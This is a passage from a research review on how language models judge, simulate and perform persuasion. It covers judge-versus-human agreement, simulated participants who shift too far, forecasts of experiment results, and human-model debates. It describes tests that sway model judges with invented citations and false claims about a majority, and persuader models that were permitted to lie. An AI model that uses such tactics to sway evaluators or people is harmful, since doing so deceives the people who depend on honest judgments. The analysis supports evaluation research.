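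These results conflict less than they seem to. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the probability that they rank a random pair of messages in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.41 gives 63%, and a correlation of 0.25 gives 58%. Noise may account for some of the gap, because the meta-analysis corrected for it and a simple count of pairs does not.

The correlation of 0.41 may overstate how useful ratings are. People who already agree with a message probably find it more persuasive, which would link ratings to attitudes even if the message changed nobody's mind. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* offers some evidence against this reading. In two surveys of 202 and 204 people about messages that appeal to fear, the data fitted better with ratings influencing persuasion than with the reverse. However, surveys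 taken at a single time are weak evidence of which came first.

Debaters rated as persuasive can also lose live debates. Robinson and colleagues ran debates that ended when one side conceded the other's opening claim or withdrew its own. When the researchers ranked debaters by wins, the models fell well down the list and the students were competitive. The researchers conclude that the models sound more persuasive than their reasoning justifies. Another possible explanation is that the models conceded too easily, since a debater who conceded lost however good its arguments were.

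The distinction matters for model judges because researchers usually validate them against human ratings. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with people's ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.41 with attitude change. The correlation between the model's scores and attitude change could then be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.99, so a model judge that agrees well with people's ratings could still be excellent or useless at predicting persuasion. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of about 0.2, which is right only if the model's scores contain no information about attitude change beyond what the ratings contain.

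### Comparisons from 2026

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between a model's choices in pairs of arguments and the share of people who preferred each argument. The model matched the human majority in 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other in 56%. This comparison favors the model, because a majority is less noisy than one person, so a person would also match a majority more often than another individual.

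Still, a correlation of 0.49 is good given how little people agreed. People choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so agreement of 56% implies a reliability of about 0.12 per person. Even with ten people judging each pair, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.76.

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o with 211 human verdicts on written justifications for choosing one debate argument over another. The two agreed in 77% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had a kappa of 0.46.

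Both of these results compare models' ratings with people's ratings, and neither measures changes of opinion. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 automated methods, found strong agreement with people for methods that score arguments, but mixed agreement for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) seems to be an exception. It compares a model judge's scores with deltas on ChangeMyView and reports a high AUC, the probability that a random successful reply scores higher than a random failed one. This is surprising because the eight models tested by Chen and colleagues agreed with the posters at a kappa below 0.2. The judge may have been able to read how the poster responded, in which case it only had to recognise a change of mind, which is much easier than predicting one. *Ψ-Bench* leaves out its score for a reply's effect when testing the judge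 on counselling data because those data include no follow-up reactions from patients, which suggests that the judge normally uses such reactions.

| Source | Human measure | What it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Share preferring each argument | Ratings with ratings | r = 0.49 |
| Dementaviciute and colleagues | Verdicts on justifications | Ratings with ratings | κ = 0.62 |
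| *Ψ-Bench* | Deltas | Ratings with changes of opinion | high AUC |
| Chen and colleagues | Deltas | Simulated with real changes of opinion | κ = 0.08–0.18 |
| Anthropic (2024) | Support before and after | Simulated with real changes of opinion | "did not correlate well" |

Reliable measures of persuasiveness can still correlate weakly with one another. Dementaviciute and colleagues used nine automated methods to rank the same 15 language models as persuaders. Some methods had a judge score the text, and others measured whether a simulated persuadee changed its stance, gave away money or accepted a false claim. Eight of the methods had reliabilities of 0.82 or above, but their rankings correlated at only 0.25 on average. Correcting for noise raised this to only 0.29, so the methods measure different things.

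Part of the disagreement comes from the persuaders, because some models refuse manipulative tasks, and leaving refusals out raised the average correlation to 0.34. The simulated persuadee may matter as well. In one method, the persuader tried to get a simulated person to eat less meat. The rankings of the 15 models were somewhat opposite for the easy-to-persuade and hard-to-persuade versions of that person (a correlation of −0.30), though with so few models that figure is not reliably different from zero. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the persuadee changed the rankings less, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.83 in the two methods the researchers checked. Rankings from two simulated persuadees can therefore match fairly closely without necessarily matching rankings from people.

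### False references, majorities and formatting

A judge that agrees with people about most arguments can still be unduly swayed by one feature, and an overall correlation would barely show it. Researchers test for this by adding the feature to an answer without changing its content. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) did this with invented references and attractive formatting, and found that both people and models were vulnerable to varying degrees.

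Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran a larger set of such tests on six model judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers added a made-up citation to one answer or told the judge that most people preferred one. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same. The first column of figures shows how often it did so when the same question was repeated unchanged.

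| Judge | No change | False citation | Claim about a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 66% | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | 79% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 80% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 | 92% | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen2 | 90% | 78% | 71% |

The judges changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts even without a false citation, so the citation accounts for between 1 percentage point (GPT-4 Turbo) and 24 points (ChatGPT). The tests of citations and majorities used 150 comparisons each, so differences of a few points are unreliable. The figures also include changes both toward and away from the answer with the citation, so they don't show how often the citation helped that answer.

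The tactics' order of influence varied between judges. Of the six judges, Claude 3.5 was the least affected by a false citation and the most affected by a claim about a majority, while ChatGPT was about equally affected by both. However, the majority claim was in the judge's instructions and the citation was in an answer, and a judge may give more weight to its instructions. Citing a book or quoting someone had more influence than giving a web address.

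Emotional wording also changed 20% to 35% of verdicts on maths and science questions, compared with at most 3% when the same question was simply repeated. The judges generally preferred the unemotional version, and fearful wording counted against an answer more than cheerful wording did. People might well also prefer a maths answer that doesn't begin with "regrettably", so we can infer little from this about emotional appeals in a debate.

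The judges in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests both authority and formatting more carefully, with 500 examples of each. It limits differences in length between the answers, because a citation makes an answer longer and a judge that favors long answers could otherwise seem to favor citations.

Ye, Wang and colleagues had no human judges, so their results don't show that models are more easily impressed than people. The success of Anthropic's most persuasive prompt suggests that invented evidence works on people too, and on ChangeMyView links and lists were related to success in much the same way for people and models. A fair comparison would have people and models judge the same pairs of answers, then subtract how often each changes its verdict when nothing has been added to the answers.

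A model can also be swayed by a cue it can detect. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias in the material they were judging, both identified the false authority in 84% of cases.

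## The same campaign tried on people and on simulated participants

A model that rates arguments much as people do may still react differently from people when it plays the person receiving them. A direct test is to give people and simulated participants the same campaign and compare how much each group's responses change, as the paired study of repeated claims did with trivia.

An experiment on environmental behaviour did this with three audiences of 1,200 each: real people, simulated copies built from real participants' data, and personas the researchers invented. Participants either read a fixed statement, talked to a standard chatbot or talked to one that personalised its messages. The campaign used one of four strategies:

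- Future self: strengthen the participant's sense of connection to the person they will become.
- Moral foundations: link the environment to basic moral concerns, such as fairness or loyalty.
- Action: focus on concrete things the participant can do.
- Free choice: let the language model choose its own approach.

People barely changed their views, while both simulated groups changed theirs several times as much, though the copies resembled people more than the invented personas did. The fixed statements give the clearest comparison, because a chatbot's messages depend on what the participant writes, so people and simulated participants would have had different conversations.

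### Why simulated participants move too far

Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, found similar exaggeration in simulated influence campaigns. They tested rhetorical strategies in 1,080 dialogues, using simulated participants with different personalities. Beliefs shifted more than they do in human studies. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that when developers optimise models for engagement, they make them less psychologically realistic.

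In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025) expect persuasion to work less well on people than in their simulation, because developers design conversational models to be agreeable.

Another possible cause is that simulated participants have so little background. A real person has years of habits and opinions when they read a message about climate policy, while a simulated one may have only a profile of a few lines, followed by a message that takes up much of the prompt. A control message on an unrelated subject would help to test this. If it also changed simulated participants' climate views, some of the movement would not be due to persuasion.

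The choice of scale can exaggerate the gap further. Al Ali and colleagues found that simulated members of a political group differed from one another less than real members do. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation were 20 points for people and 10 for simulated participants, a two-point shift in both groups would be 0.1 standard deviations for people and 0.2 for simulated participants, who would then seem twice as persuadable. Comparisons of how far each group moved should therefore use the original scale.

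### A correlation across four strategies

In the environmental experiment, average policy support after the campaign had a correlation of −0.912 between people and artificial participants across the four strategies. Taken at face value, this means the ranking of the strategies was almost completely reversed, with those that left people most supportive leaving artificial participants least supportive.

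But the correlation is based on only four points. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and follow bell curves, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The p-value, which is the chance of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.912, is then 1 − 0.912 = 0.088. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.00 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with a negative correlation, no correlation or a modest positive one.

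The researchers nevertheless concluded that simulated participants approximate human trends. The ranking of strategies cannot support that conclusion, because its best estimate suggests the opposite. The simulated participants could resemble people in other ways, such as in their average answers, without responding to the same strategies.

The scores were also taken after the campaign and don't measure change, so they include any differences in what the groups thought beforehand. With 1,200 people spread evenly over four strategies, each strategy has 300. If policy support had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, two random groups of 300 would differ by about 1.3 points on average even if nobody had seen a campaign. When a campaign barely changes people's views, a difference of that size can easily determine the ranking.

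### How little the strategies differ among people

Larger effects would not necessarily make the ranking clearer. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against the views of Americans on immigration (1,862 people) and on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom (1,819 people). They tested four approaches, which they expected to rank in this order, from weakest to strongest:

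1. a single generic message
2. a single message customised to the person's traits and beliefs
3. a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
4. a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model drew out the person's own reasons for changing

The expected order came from theories of persuasion. Customised messages should suit the recipient better, and conversation should encourage elaboration, or careful thinking.

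The approaches generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale relative to control groups, but their effects did not rank in the expected order. The first three did about equally well. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no reliable effect on attitudes toward immigration.

The approaches may have had similar effects partly because they used similar arguments. When the researchers compared one-sentence summaries of the arguments, the content overlapped heavily across approaches. The experiment therefore shows that changing how a model delivers an argument made little difference. Strategies with different content, such as statistics and moving stories, might differ more in their effects.

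Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take nine times as many people, or at least 16,000. If two strategies really did differ by 0.5 points, a study as precise as theirs would put them in the wrong order about one time in six. (This assumes the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points.)

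Running more simulated participants is inexpensive, but it would make only the artificial ranking more precise, and the comparison would still depend on the noisy human ranking. Model predictions could help when used alongside human answers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies this approach and calls simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people.

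For instance, a model could predict each participant's answer from their profile before they see a message. Researchers could then adjust the real answers for those predictions when comparing messages. Predictions that correlated at 0.5 with the answers would remove a quarter of the variance, so 750 people would give about the same precision as 1,000. Because the model isn't given the message, any tendency it has to overreact to persuasion could not affect the result. Researchers can also adjust for participants' own answers from before the campaign, which may work better, so the model would be useful only if its predictions added precision beyond that.

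### Predicting the results of many experiments

Other research suggests that models can predict how people respond to persuasion much better than the environmental experiment implies. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond and calculated the effects from its answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters.

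The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. In the published version, correlations stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have memorised the results. But it consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which does not lower the correlation.

Differences between the experiments also make a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose that the true effects in a varied collection have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a model's predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between predictions and true effects is then:

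r = 5 / √(5² + 3²) = 0.86

Now suppose that the same model predicts the effects of several strategies within one campaign, where the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points:

r = 0.5 / √(0.5² + 3²) = 0.16

The correlation falls because the model's errors are now much larger than the differences between strategies, even though the model is no worse than before. The fall may be smaller in practice, because some errors affect every strategy in a campaign equally and don't change the ranking. If only 1 point of error were specific to each strategy, the correlation would be 0.45.

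The published version includes a test closer to this case. It covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments on the same outcome. The correlations were lower than in the main collection, but about as high as those for the pooled forecasts of experts. So a model may be no worse than experts at choosing between similar messages, even if the task is difficult for both.

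Forecasting as an outsider also differs from reacting as a participant. A forecaster can use general knowledge, for example that one message rarely changes a political opinion by much. A model playing the participant has to give its own answer, so any tendency to agree with the message directly affects the result. This may have happened when models answered as the poster on ChangeMyView. The method of Hewitt and colleagues falls between the two, because the model simulates responses but the researchers want only the average effect.

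Researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, an older model, was 0.07.

Success also varies by subject. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy. Accuracy was uneven, so the average is a poor guide to any one experiment. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict. This matters for persuasion because social proof and unity both rely on social norms.

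### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Developers of simulated users often check them by comparing their answers with those of real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check also identifies the simulations that respond correctly to persuasion. The check can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a campaign moves people by 3 points, but each simulated participant repeats the real person's opinion from before the campaign. The simulated answers will be close to the real ones, but the simulated effect will be zero. Now suppose another simulation places everyone 20 points too high, both with and without the campaign. Its answers will be inaccurate, but it will estimate the effect exactly.

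Li and Ji used a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions with 59,508 people in 62 countries. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models by current standards, answer as these participants, based on their profiles. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a 100-point scale and also tested two regression methods fitted to human data.

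The table gives average errors in points. Individual error is the gap between a simulated answer and the real participant's answer, and effect error is the gap between the predicted and actual effects of an intervention.

| Method | Individual error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|
| Models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Models given examples of similar people | 22.8–25.0 | worse than basic in 8 of 9 comparisons |
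| Models reasoning through a psychological theory | mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |
| Regression methods | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

With the basic prompt, the models were nearly as good as regression at reproducing individual answers but about twice as bad as regression at estimating effects. Giving them examples of similar people made their answers more realistic but usually made their effect estimates less accurate. Claude's error in estimating the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers would therefore have been a poor way to get accurate effect estimates.

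Realism was no better at predicting where a simulation would work. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Li and Ji also found no consistent relation in two other international experiments, which had 20,785 participants in total.

To see what the models were responding to, Li and Ji edited the text of three interventions: one citing the scientific consensus, one describing a growing social norm and one using the future-self strategy. When they reversed the persuasive force of the consensus message, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, as it should if the model was responding to the content. Its predictions for action made less sense, because reversing the message lowered the predicted effect by 1.3 points, but merely removing its persuasive force raised it by 3.5.

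GPT-4o-mini seemed to predict people's actions partly from their beliefs. In the human data, individuals' answers about belief and action had a correlation of only 0.11. In the model's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt to reason through Value-Belief-Norm theory, which explains environmental action by people's values and beliefs. Ahnert and colleagues found a similarly strong link in their simulated dialogues, where attitudes towards eating less meat correlated at 0.96 with intentions to do so. They note that correlations this high are uncommon in real data and may reflect the two extreme characters they simulated, one easy to persuade and one hard.

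Telling the model that behaviour changes less and more slowly than attitudes did not reliably improve its estimates for action. The error fell by 2.1 points for the consensus message, barely changed for the social norm and rose by 8.1 points for the future-self strategy. The model had already underestimated the future-self strategy's effect on action. Simulated participants therefore do not exaggerate every effect, and shrinking all their reactions by the same factor would make some estimates worse.

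These results also weaken the common argument that simulations can be trusted because they behave as theory predicts. Al Ali and colleagues report that their dialogues reproduced the interaction patterns that theory predicts, and Ahnert and colleagues count consistency with theory in their simulation's favour. But models are trained on text that describes these theories. Motivational interviews could be the most persuasive approach in a simulation because textbooks recommend them, even though the people in the experiment by Argyle and colleagues responded to them least.

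In the climate experiment, the theory-based prompt gave the most accurate effect sizes but distorted the ranking of the interventions. Among people, an intervention's effect on belief had almost no correlation with its effect on action (−0.03), whereas in GPT-4o-mini's simulation the correlation was 0.82. Anyone using that simulation to find the intervention that best changes behaviour would mostly be choosing the one that best changes belief.

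## Live conversations between people and models

The climate interventions were fixed texts, so everyone in a group received the same message. In a conversation, the persuader can adapt to each reply, and the persuadee can argue back and change the persuader's position instead.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how much people and GPT-4o influenced each other. They recruited 266 people in the US and gave each a question to debate from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. After the participant stated a view, the model took the opposite side. In the prompt, they told it to start from strong agreement or disagreement but allowed it to "evolve" its stance if the user raised compelling points. The conversation lasted at least ten minutes. In one group, the model also received a profile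 of the participant. A control group read a single statement from the model instead of chatting.

The table shows how far each side's rating changed on a five-point scale of agreement.

| Group | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Chatted with the standard model | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatted with the personalised model | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The contrast between people and the model is smaller than Jiang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that people barely changed their opinions while the model changed substantially. People who read a statement changed by an average of 0.75 points, and people who chatted changed only a little more. The model's change is zero in the first row only because it had no conversation to react to. The averages also ignore direction, so a person who moved further from the model's side counts the same as one who moved closer. The model started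 at the end of the scale, so it could move only towards the participant.

The researchers also report that personalisation made the model more flexible. But the difference between the two chat groups, 0.29 points with a margin of error of about 0.34, could be due to chance.

The study used GPT-4.1 to label each message for ten persuasion strategies taken from research on charity appeals. Seven are appeals, including logic, emotion, credibility and personal stories. Three are questions about the other side's opinions, past experiences or familiarity with relevant organisations. GPT-4.1 then compared each side's consecutive messages and marked whether the writer's agreement with the proposal had risen, fallen or stayed the same. A tactic counted as effective if a change followed it, apparently in either direction.

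According to the paper's text, the model shifted after 41% of people's logical appeals, 40% of their emotional appeals and 40% of their personal stories. These percentages don't support a figure caption in the paper that lists emotion and personal stories as the human tactics most likely to shift the model.

To measure the model's influence on people, the researchers counted only the 73 participants who said they had changed their opinion. Among them, a change followed 50% of the model's logical appeals, 45% of its questions about their opinions and 83% of its questions about organisations or sources. Leaving out everyone who kept their opinion probably inflates all three rates, so they don't show how often a logical appeal works on people in general. Logical appeals did little better than questions about opinions, which were the model's most common tactic.

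The 83% is hard to interpret too. In the researchers' example, the model's question was about the criteria that an organisation monitoring age checks should meet. The participant listed some conditions, and GPT-4.1 classified this as a move towards the proposal. But the participant may have accepted age checks on those conditions all along.

Participants rated the model's personal stories as persuasive 50% of the time, more often than any other tactic. GPT-4o has no experiences of its own, and in the researchers' example it built its reply around the participant's experience. That participant called the message persuasive but became more attached to their original view. People may well enjoy hearing their own story repeated as evidence, but their enjoyment is a poor sign that the model has changed their mind.

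### Emotion in conversation and on Reddit

On ChangeMyView, models accepted purely emotional replies about half as often as purely logical ones, but in the conversations with GPT-4o, emotion and logic worked equally well. Several things could explain this conflict, and some would tell us more about models than others.

One possible explanation is that the two studies categorized emotional messages differently. The Reddit result covers replies that used pathos alone, while Jiang and colleagues counted any message with an emotional appeal, even if most of it was reasoning. In the Reddit study, models also responded well to emotion when it came with logos and ethos. A model that discounts emotion on its own but not when it comes with reasons could produce both results.

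The labels are also unreliable. One of the researchers checked 50 messages written by people and found that 30 of the 61 strategy labels GPT-4.1 had assigned were wrong. Errors on this scale make tactics look more alike than they are. Suppose emotional messages shift the model 50% of the time and all others 30%. If half of the messages labelled emotional are not, the measured rate for emotional messages will be 40%.

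One participant wrote that it felt "dystopian" for companies to sell every piece of information about people's movements. The model replied that it understood the concern and that such data collection can feel intrusive. GPT-4.1 marked this as a change of stance, but acknowledging a concern isn't the same as changing position. People who express feelings probably receive more replies like this than people who cite statistics, which would make emotional appeals look more effective than they are.

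Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the stance labels, but this doesn't show that the model's position changed if the reviewers also counted a softer tone as a change. The model's final ratings are better evidence, but the researchers did not relate them to particular tactics. The ratings also exactly matched the stance that human raters and GPT-4.1 saw in the model's closing argument in only 66% of cases.

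The model's role could also matter. In the Reddit data, each model played a stranger who had written a post. Here, GPT-4o was an assistant talking to a user, and developers train assistants to acknowledge what users say and feel. Emotional appeals might therefore persuade a model acting as an assistant but not the same model playing somebody else. The Reddit data can't show whether this is true, because none of those models was talking to a real user.

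Finally, participants chose their own tactics. Someone who tells a personal story presumably has a relevant one, which may make their whole case stronger. Changes of stance also became rarer as conversations went on, so a tactic that people usually use early would appear more effective than one they usually use later.

The different categories and the softened replies could explain the conflict even if models respond to emotion in the same way. A direct test would show a model the same argument with and without an emotional sentence, both as an assistant and as a simulated user, and ask for a numerical rating each time. If the sentence raised the rating only for the assistant, accommodation would be the likely cause. If it changed the tone of the reply but not the rating, the conflict would come from how the responses were measured.

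### Which appeals went with changes in people

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5. The model argued against each participant's initial position and was allowed to lie. Across 171 conversations, people moved further towards the model's side when it argued about the claim than when it talked about something else, though the comparison group had only nine people.

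The evidence on tactics comes from smaller samples. GPT-5.1 scored each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 for logos, pathos and ethos, and the researchers related the average scores to how far people moved. In 32 conversations about standard debate topics, people moved about 10 points less when the persuader's average ethos score was one standard deviation higher. The estimate for logos was almost the same, about 9 points less. Only the ethos result was statistically significant, but that doesn't justify ranking logos above ethos. The estimate for pathos was near zero, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

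The researchers also reanalysed 750 earlier debates and found some support for the ethos result. In those debates, an increase of one standard deviation in ethos lowered the odds of a higher agreement rating by 15%, while logos and pathos again had no clear effect.

A separate sample of 84 people discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. Their beliefs followed two broad paths. In one group, 44 people moved by an average of 4 points. The other 40 people moved mostly early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back, ending an average of 44 points from where they started. One standard deviation more pathos, or emotional appeal, roughly doubled the odds of being in the second group, though the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from barely above 1 to about 4.4. Emotional appeals were associated with larger changes in this sample but not in the other two.

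The researchers measured beliefs after each message but averaged the tactic scores over the whole conversation, so their analysis can't show whether an emotional appeal came before or after a person's beliefs changed. GPT-5 may have made more emotional appeals once someone began to waver, or cited more credentials to someone who kept doubting it.

In a much larger project, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the US, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the conversations caused the change, at least among people who knew the model would try to persuade them.

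The researchers also analysed 27 rhetorical strategies in the models' messages. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. The models used emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to pre-empt objections less often, and these were less persuasive. A referee's summary in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript behind the article, also associates politeness and personalised replies with more persuasion.

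"Factual" here describes the kind of claim, not whether it was true. Lin and colleagues found inaccurate claims in all three countries, with more coming from models supporting right-wing candidates. According to the referee's report, accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success. Offering checkable information seems to be what matters, whether or not anyone checks it.

### Tactics that speakers choose and tactics that researchers assign

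The same referee objected that the link between strategies and persuasion was correlational. The researchers had randomly assigned a candidate to each conversation, but the model chose its strategies as it went along, partly in response to the voter.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half of voters are open-minded and half are hostile, and that whatever the model writes, open-minded voters move 5 points and hostile voters move 1. Open-minded voters ask questions, so the model gives facts to 80% of them and to only 20% of hostile voters. Voters will then move an average of 4.2 points in conversations with facts and 1.8 points in those without. Facts will seem to add 2.4 points even though they have no effect.

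Assigning tactics at random shows whether they cause people to change their minds. Anthropic assigned the prompts for its written arguments, and logic and evidence persuaded people more than emotion in that study too, so facts probably do help cause the change. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a similar pattern in a related paper, where the most persuasive bots gave the most information and didn't necessarily tell the best story.

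But a model told to use a tactic may use it differently from a speaker who chooses it. A speaker can save emotion for a suitable moment, while a model instructed to be emotional may do so throughout the conversation, even where it makes no sense. An experiment that assigns emotion therefore measures the effect of the instruction, and it could show a poor result even if a well-timed emotional story would have worked.

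As a compromise, researchers could let the model write its reply freely, then randomly decide whether to remove the emotional part before sending it. They would compare only replies in which the model had used emotion, and chance would determine who saw the emotional part. To separate the effect of emotion from the effect of length, they could replace the removed part with neutral text.

### How a simulated persuadee's beliefs move

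Moore, Goodman and colleagues also replaced their human participants with a language model. They gave it a starting belief and asked for a new rating after each message. GPT-5.4 then scored how human each conversation and its ratings looked. The plainly prompted model scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for real people. Since the judge was also a model, the gap shows only that the simulation looked less human to GPT-5.4.

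The problem was clearer when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a script that repeated one sentence every turn, stating that the claim was true or that it was false. On average, the script moved the simulated persuadee 7.6 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, the persuadee started at 3% in favour of letting governments censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%, while the repeated sentence moved it to 92%.

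Nobody tested the script on people, so there is no human figure to compare. But repeating a claim usually shifts people's truth ratings by a fraction of a standard deviation, and the model's 89-point jump is far larger. The model may have treated the sentence as information about the right answer, or simply agreed with it.

This weakness also affected how the persuaders ranked. When the researchers tested five recent models alongside the script, which only repeated its conclusion, the script came second, ahead of four frontier models from different companies.

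The same simulated persuadee appeared accurate in a different test, in which the researchers gave it a real participant's starting beliefs and compared the final beliefs of the two. Its average error across the main claim and related beliefs was 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.151 between real people who had started with similar beliefs. But those people ended up so far apart that this test can hardly distinguish a good simulation from a bad one. The test also used GPT-5's ordinary arguments, so it could not show how the simulated persuadee reacts to bare assertions.

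The researchers' own alternative keeps an explicit set of linked beliefs and updates them by a rule. An argument for the persuader's side multiplies the odds of a relevant belief by:

1 + f × u

Here u is how clearly the argument supports that side, from 0 to 1, and f combines the argument's relevance with its rhetorical force. With f = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, so a belief of 20% rises to 26%. A language model then writes a reply that matches the updated beliefs.

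This version scored 81.3 for human-likeness and was swayed less by the script than by GPT-5. However, its resistance to bare assertion is largely a result of its design, because an assertion without reasons, emotion or credentials has little rhetorical force. The researchers also set how strongly each simulated person responds to logos, pathos and ethos, so a simulated person who prefers emotion to logic isn't evidence that real people do.

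### A rational bot and human persuadees

An artificial persuadee can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to get a persuadee to choose proposal A out of three. Nine facts describe the proposals' effects, for instance on safety, development speed and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine. The persuadee doesn't know four of them and initially prefers proposal C, but would choose B if it knew them all. To get it to choose A, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back others.

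The persuader can see what the persuadee knows and wants in the "revealed" version, but has to ask or guess in the "hidden" version. The researchers designed it to test whether persuaders can work out someone's mental state and plan around it.

The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They first faced a bot that always chose the best proposal given its assigned values and the facts it had. The bot answered questions honestly but volunteered no information, and flattery and emotional appeals could not affect its choice. Other persuaders then faced people who had the same kind of assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well, and finally people who acted on their own values. The table shows how often the bot or person chose the persuader's proposal.

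| Persuadee | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden version, people were far better than o3 at persuading the bot. They had no such advantage with human persuadees, where o3's rates were higher, but by amounts that could be due to chance. In the revealed version, o3 did better than people with all three kinds of persuadee. The 94% rate represents 17 of 18 games.

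Persuaders also asked people fewer questions than they asked the bot. In the hidden version, o3 asked the bot 4.7 questions per game about what it knew or wanted, but asked people with assigned values only 0.4. Human persuaders asked the bot 6.1 and the people 1.6. To separate the effect of persuaders' behavior from differences in how people and the bot decide, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same messages those people received.

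| Persuader | People's actual choices | Bot's choices on the same messages |
|---|---|---|
| o3, hidden | 51% | 2% |
| People, hidden | 34% | 2% |
| o3, revealed | 66% | 17% |
| People, revealed | 35% | 0% |

The third row shows that similar overall persuasion rates don't mean the same messages work on people and the bot. In the revealed version, o3 persuaded the bot in 65% of games and people in 66%, but the rates matched only because o3 wrote different messages to each. The messages that persuaded people would have persuaded the bot far less often.

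People agreed more often than the bot did, but not because they reasoned badly. They made the bot's choice in 61% of games and an equally good choice, given what they knew, in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better than the bot's once all the facts were taken into account. People agreed more often partly because, when two proposals seemed equally good, they could do the persuader a favour without giving anything up, while the bot always kept its first choice. People also volunteered what they wanted or asked for the facts they lacked, so the persuader didn't have to find out.

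However, the people being persuaded were probably more careful than average. The researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games with assigned values because the person's first choice did not fit those values. People who ignored their instructions might have been easier or harder to persuade.

The bot's strictness shows how much a persuader's apparent skill depends on rules that a designer might consider minor, such as what happens in a tie. Against the bot, a persuader who couldn't see its values had to ask about them before deciding what to reveal. With people, o3 asked almost nothing, revealed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders and still won about half of its games. The bot is not a language model, so its strictness isn't evidence of how models respond to persuasion.

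## How training turns a difference in the audience into a difference in tactics

In the experiment with the rational bot, o3 wrote different kinds of messages for the bot and for people. Training on simulated users can make such an adjustment permanent, and a short formula gives the size of the resulting policy shift.

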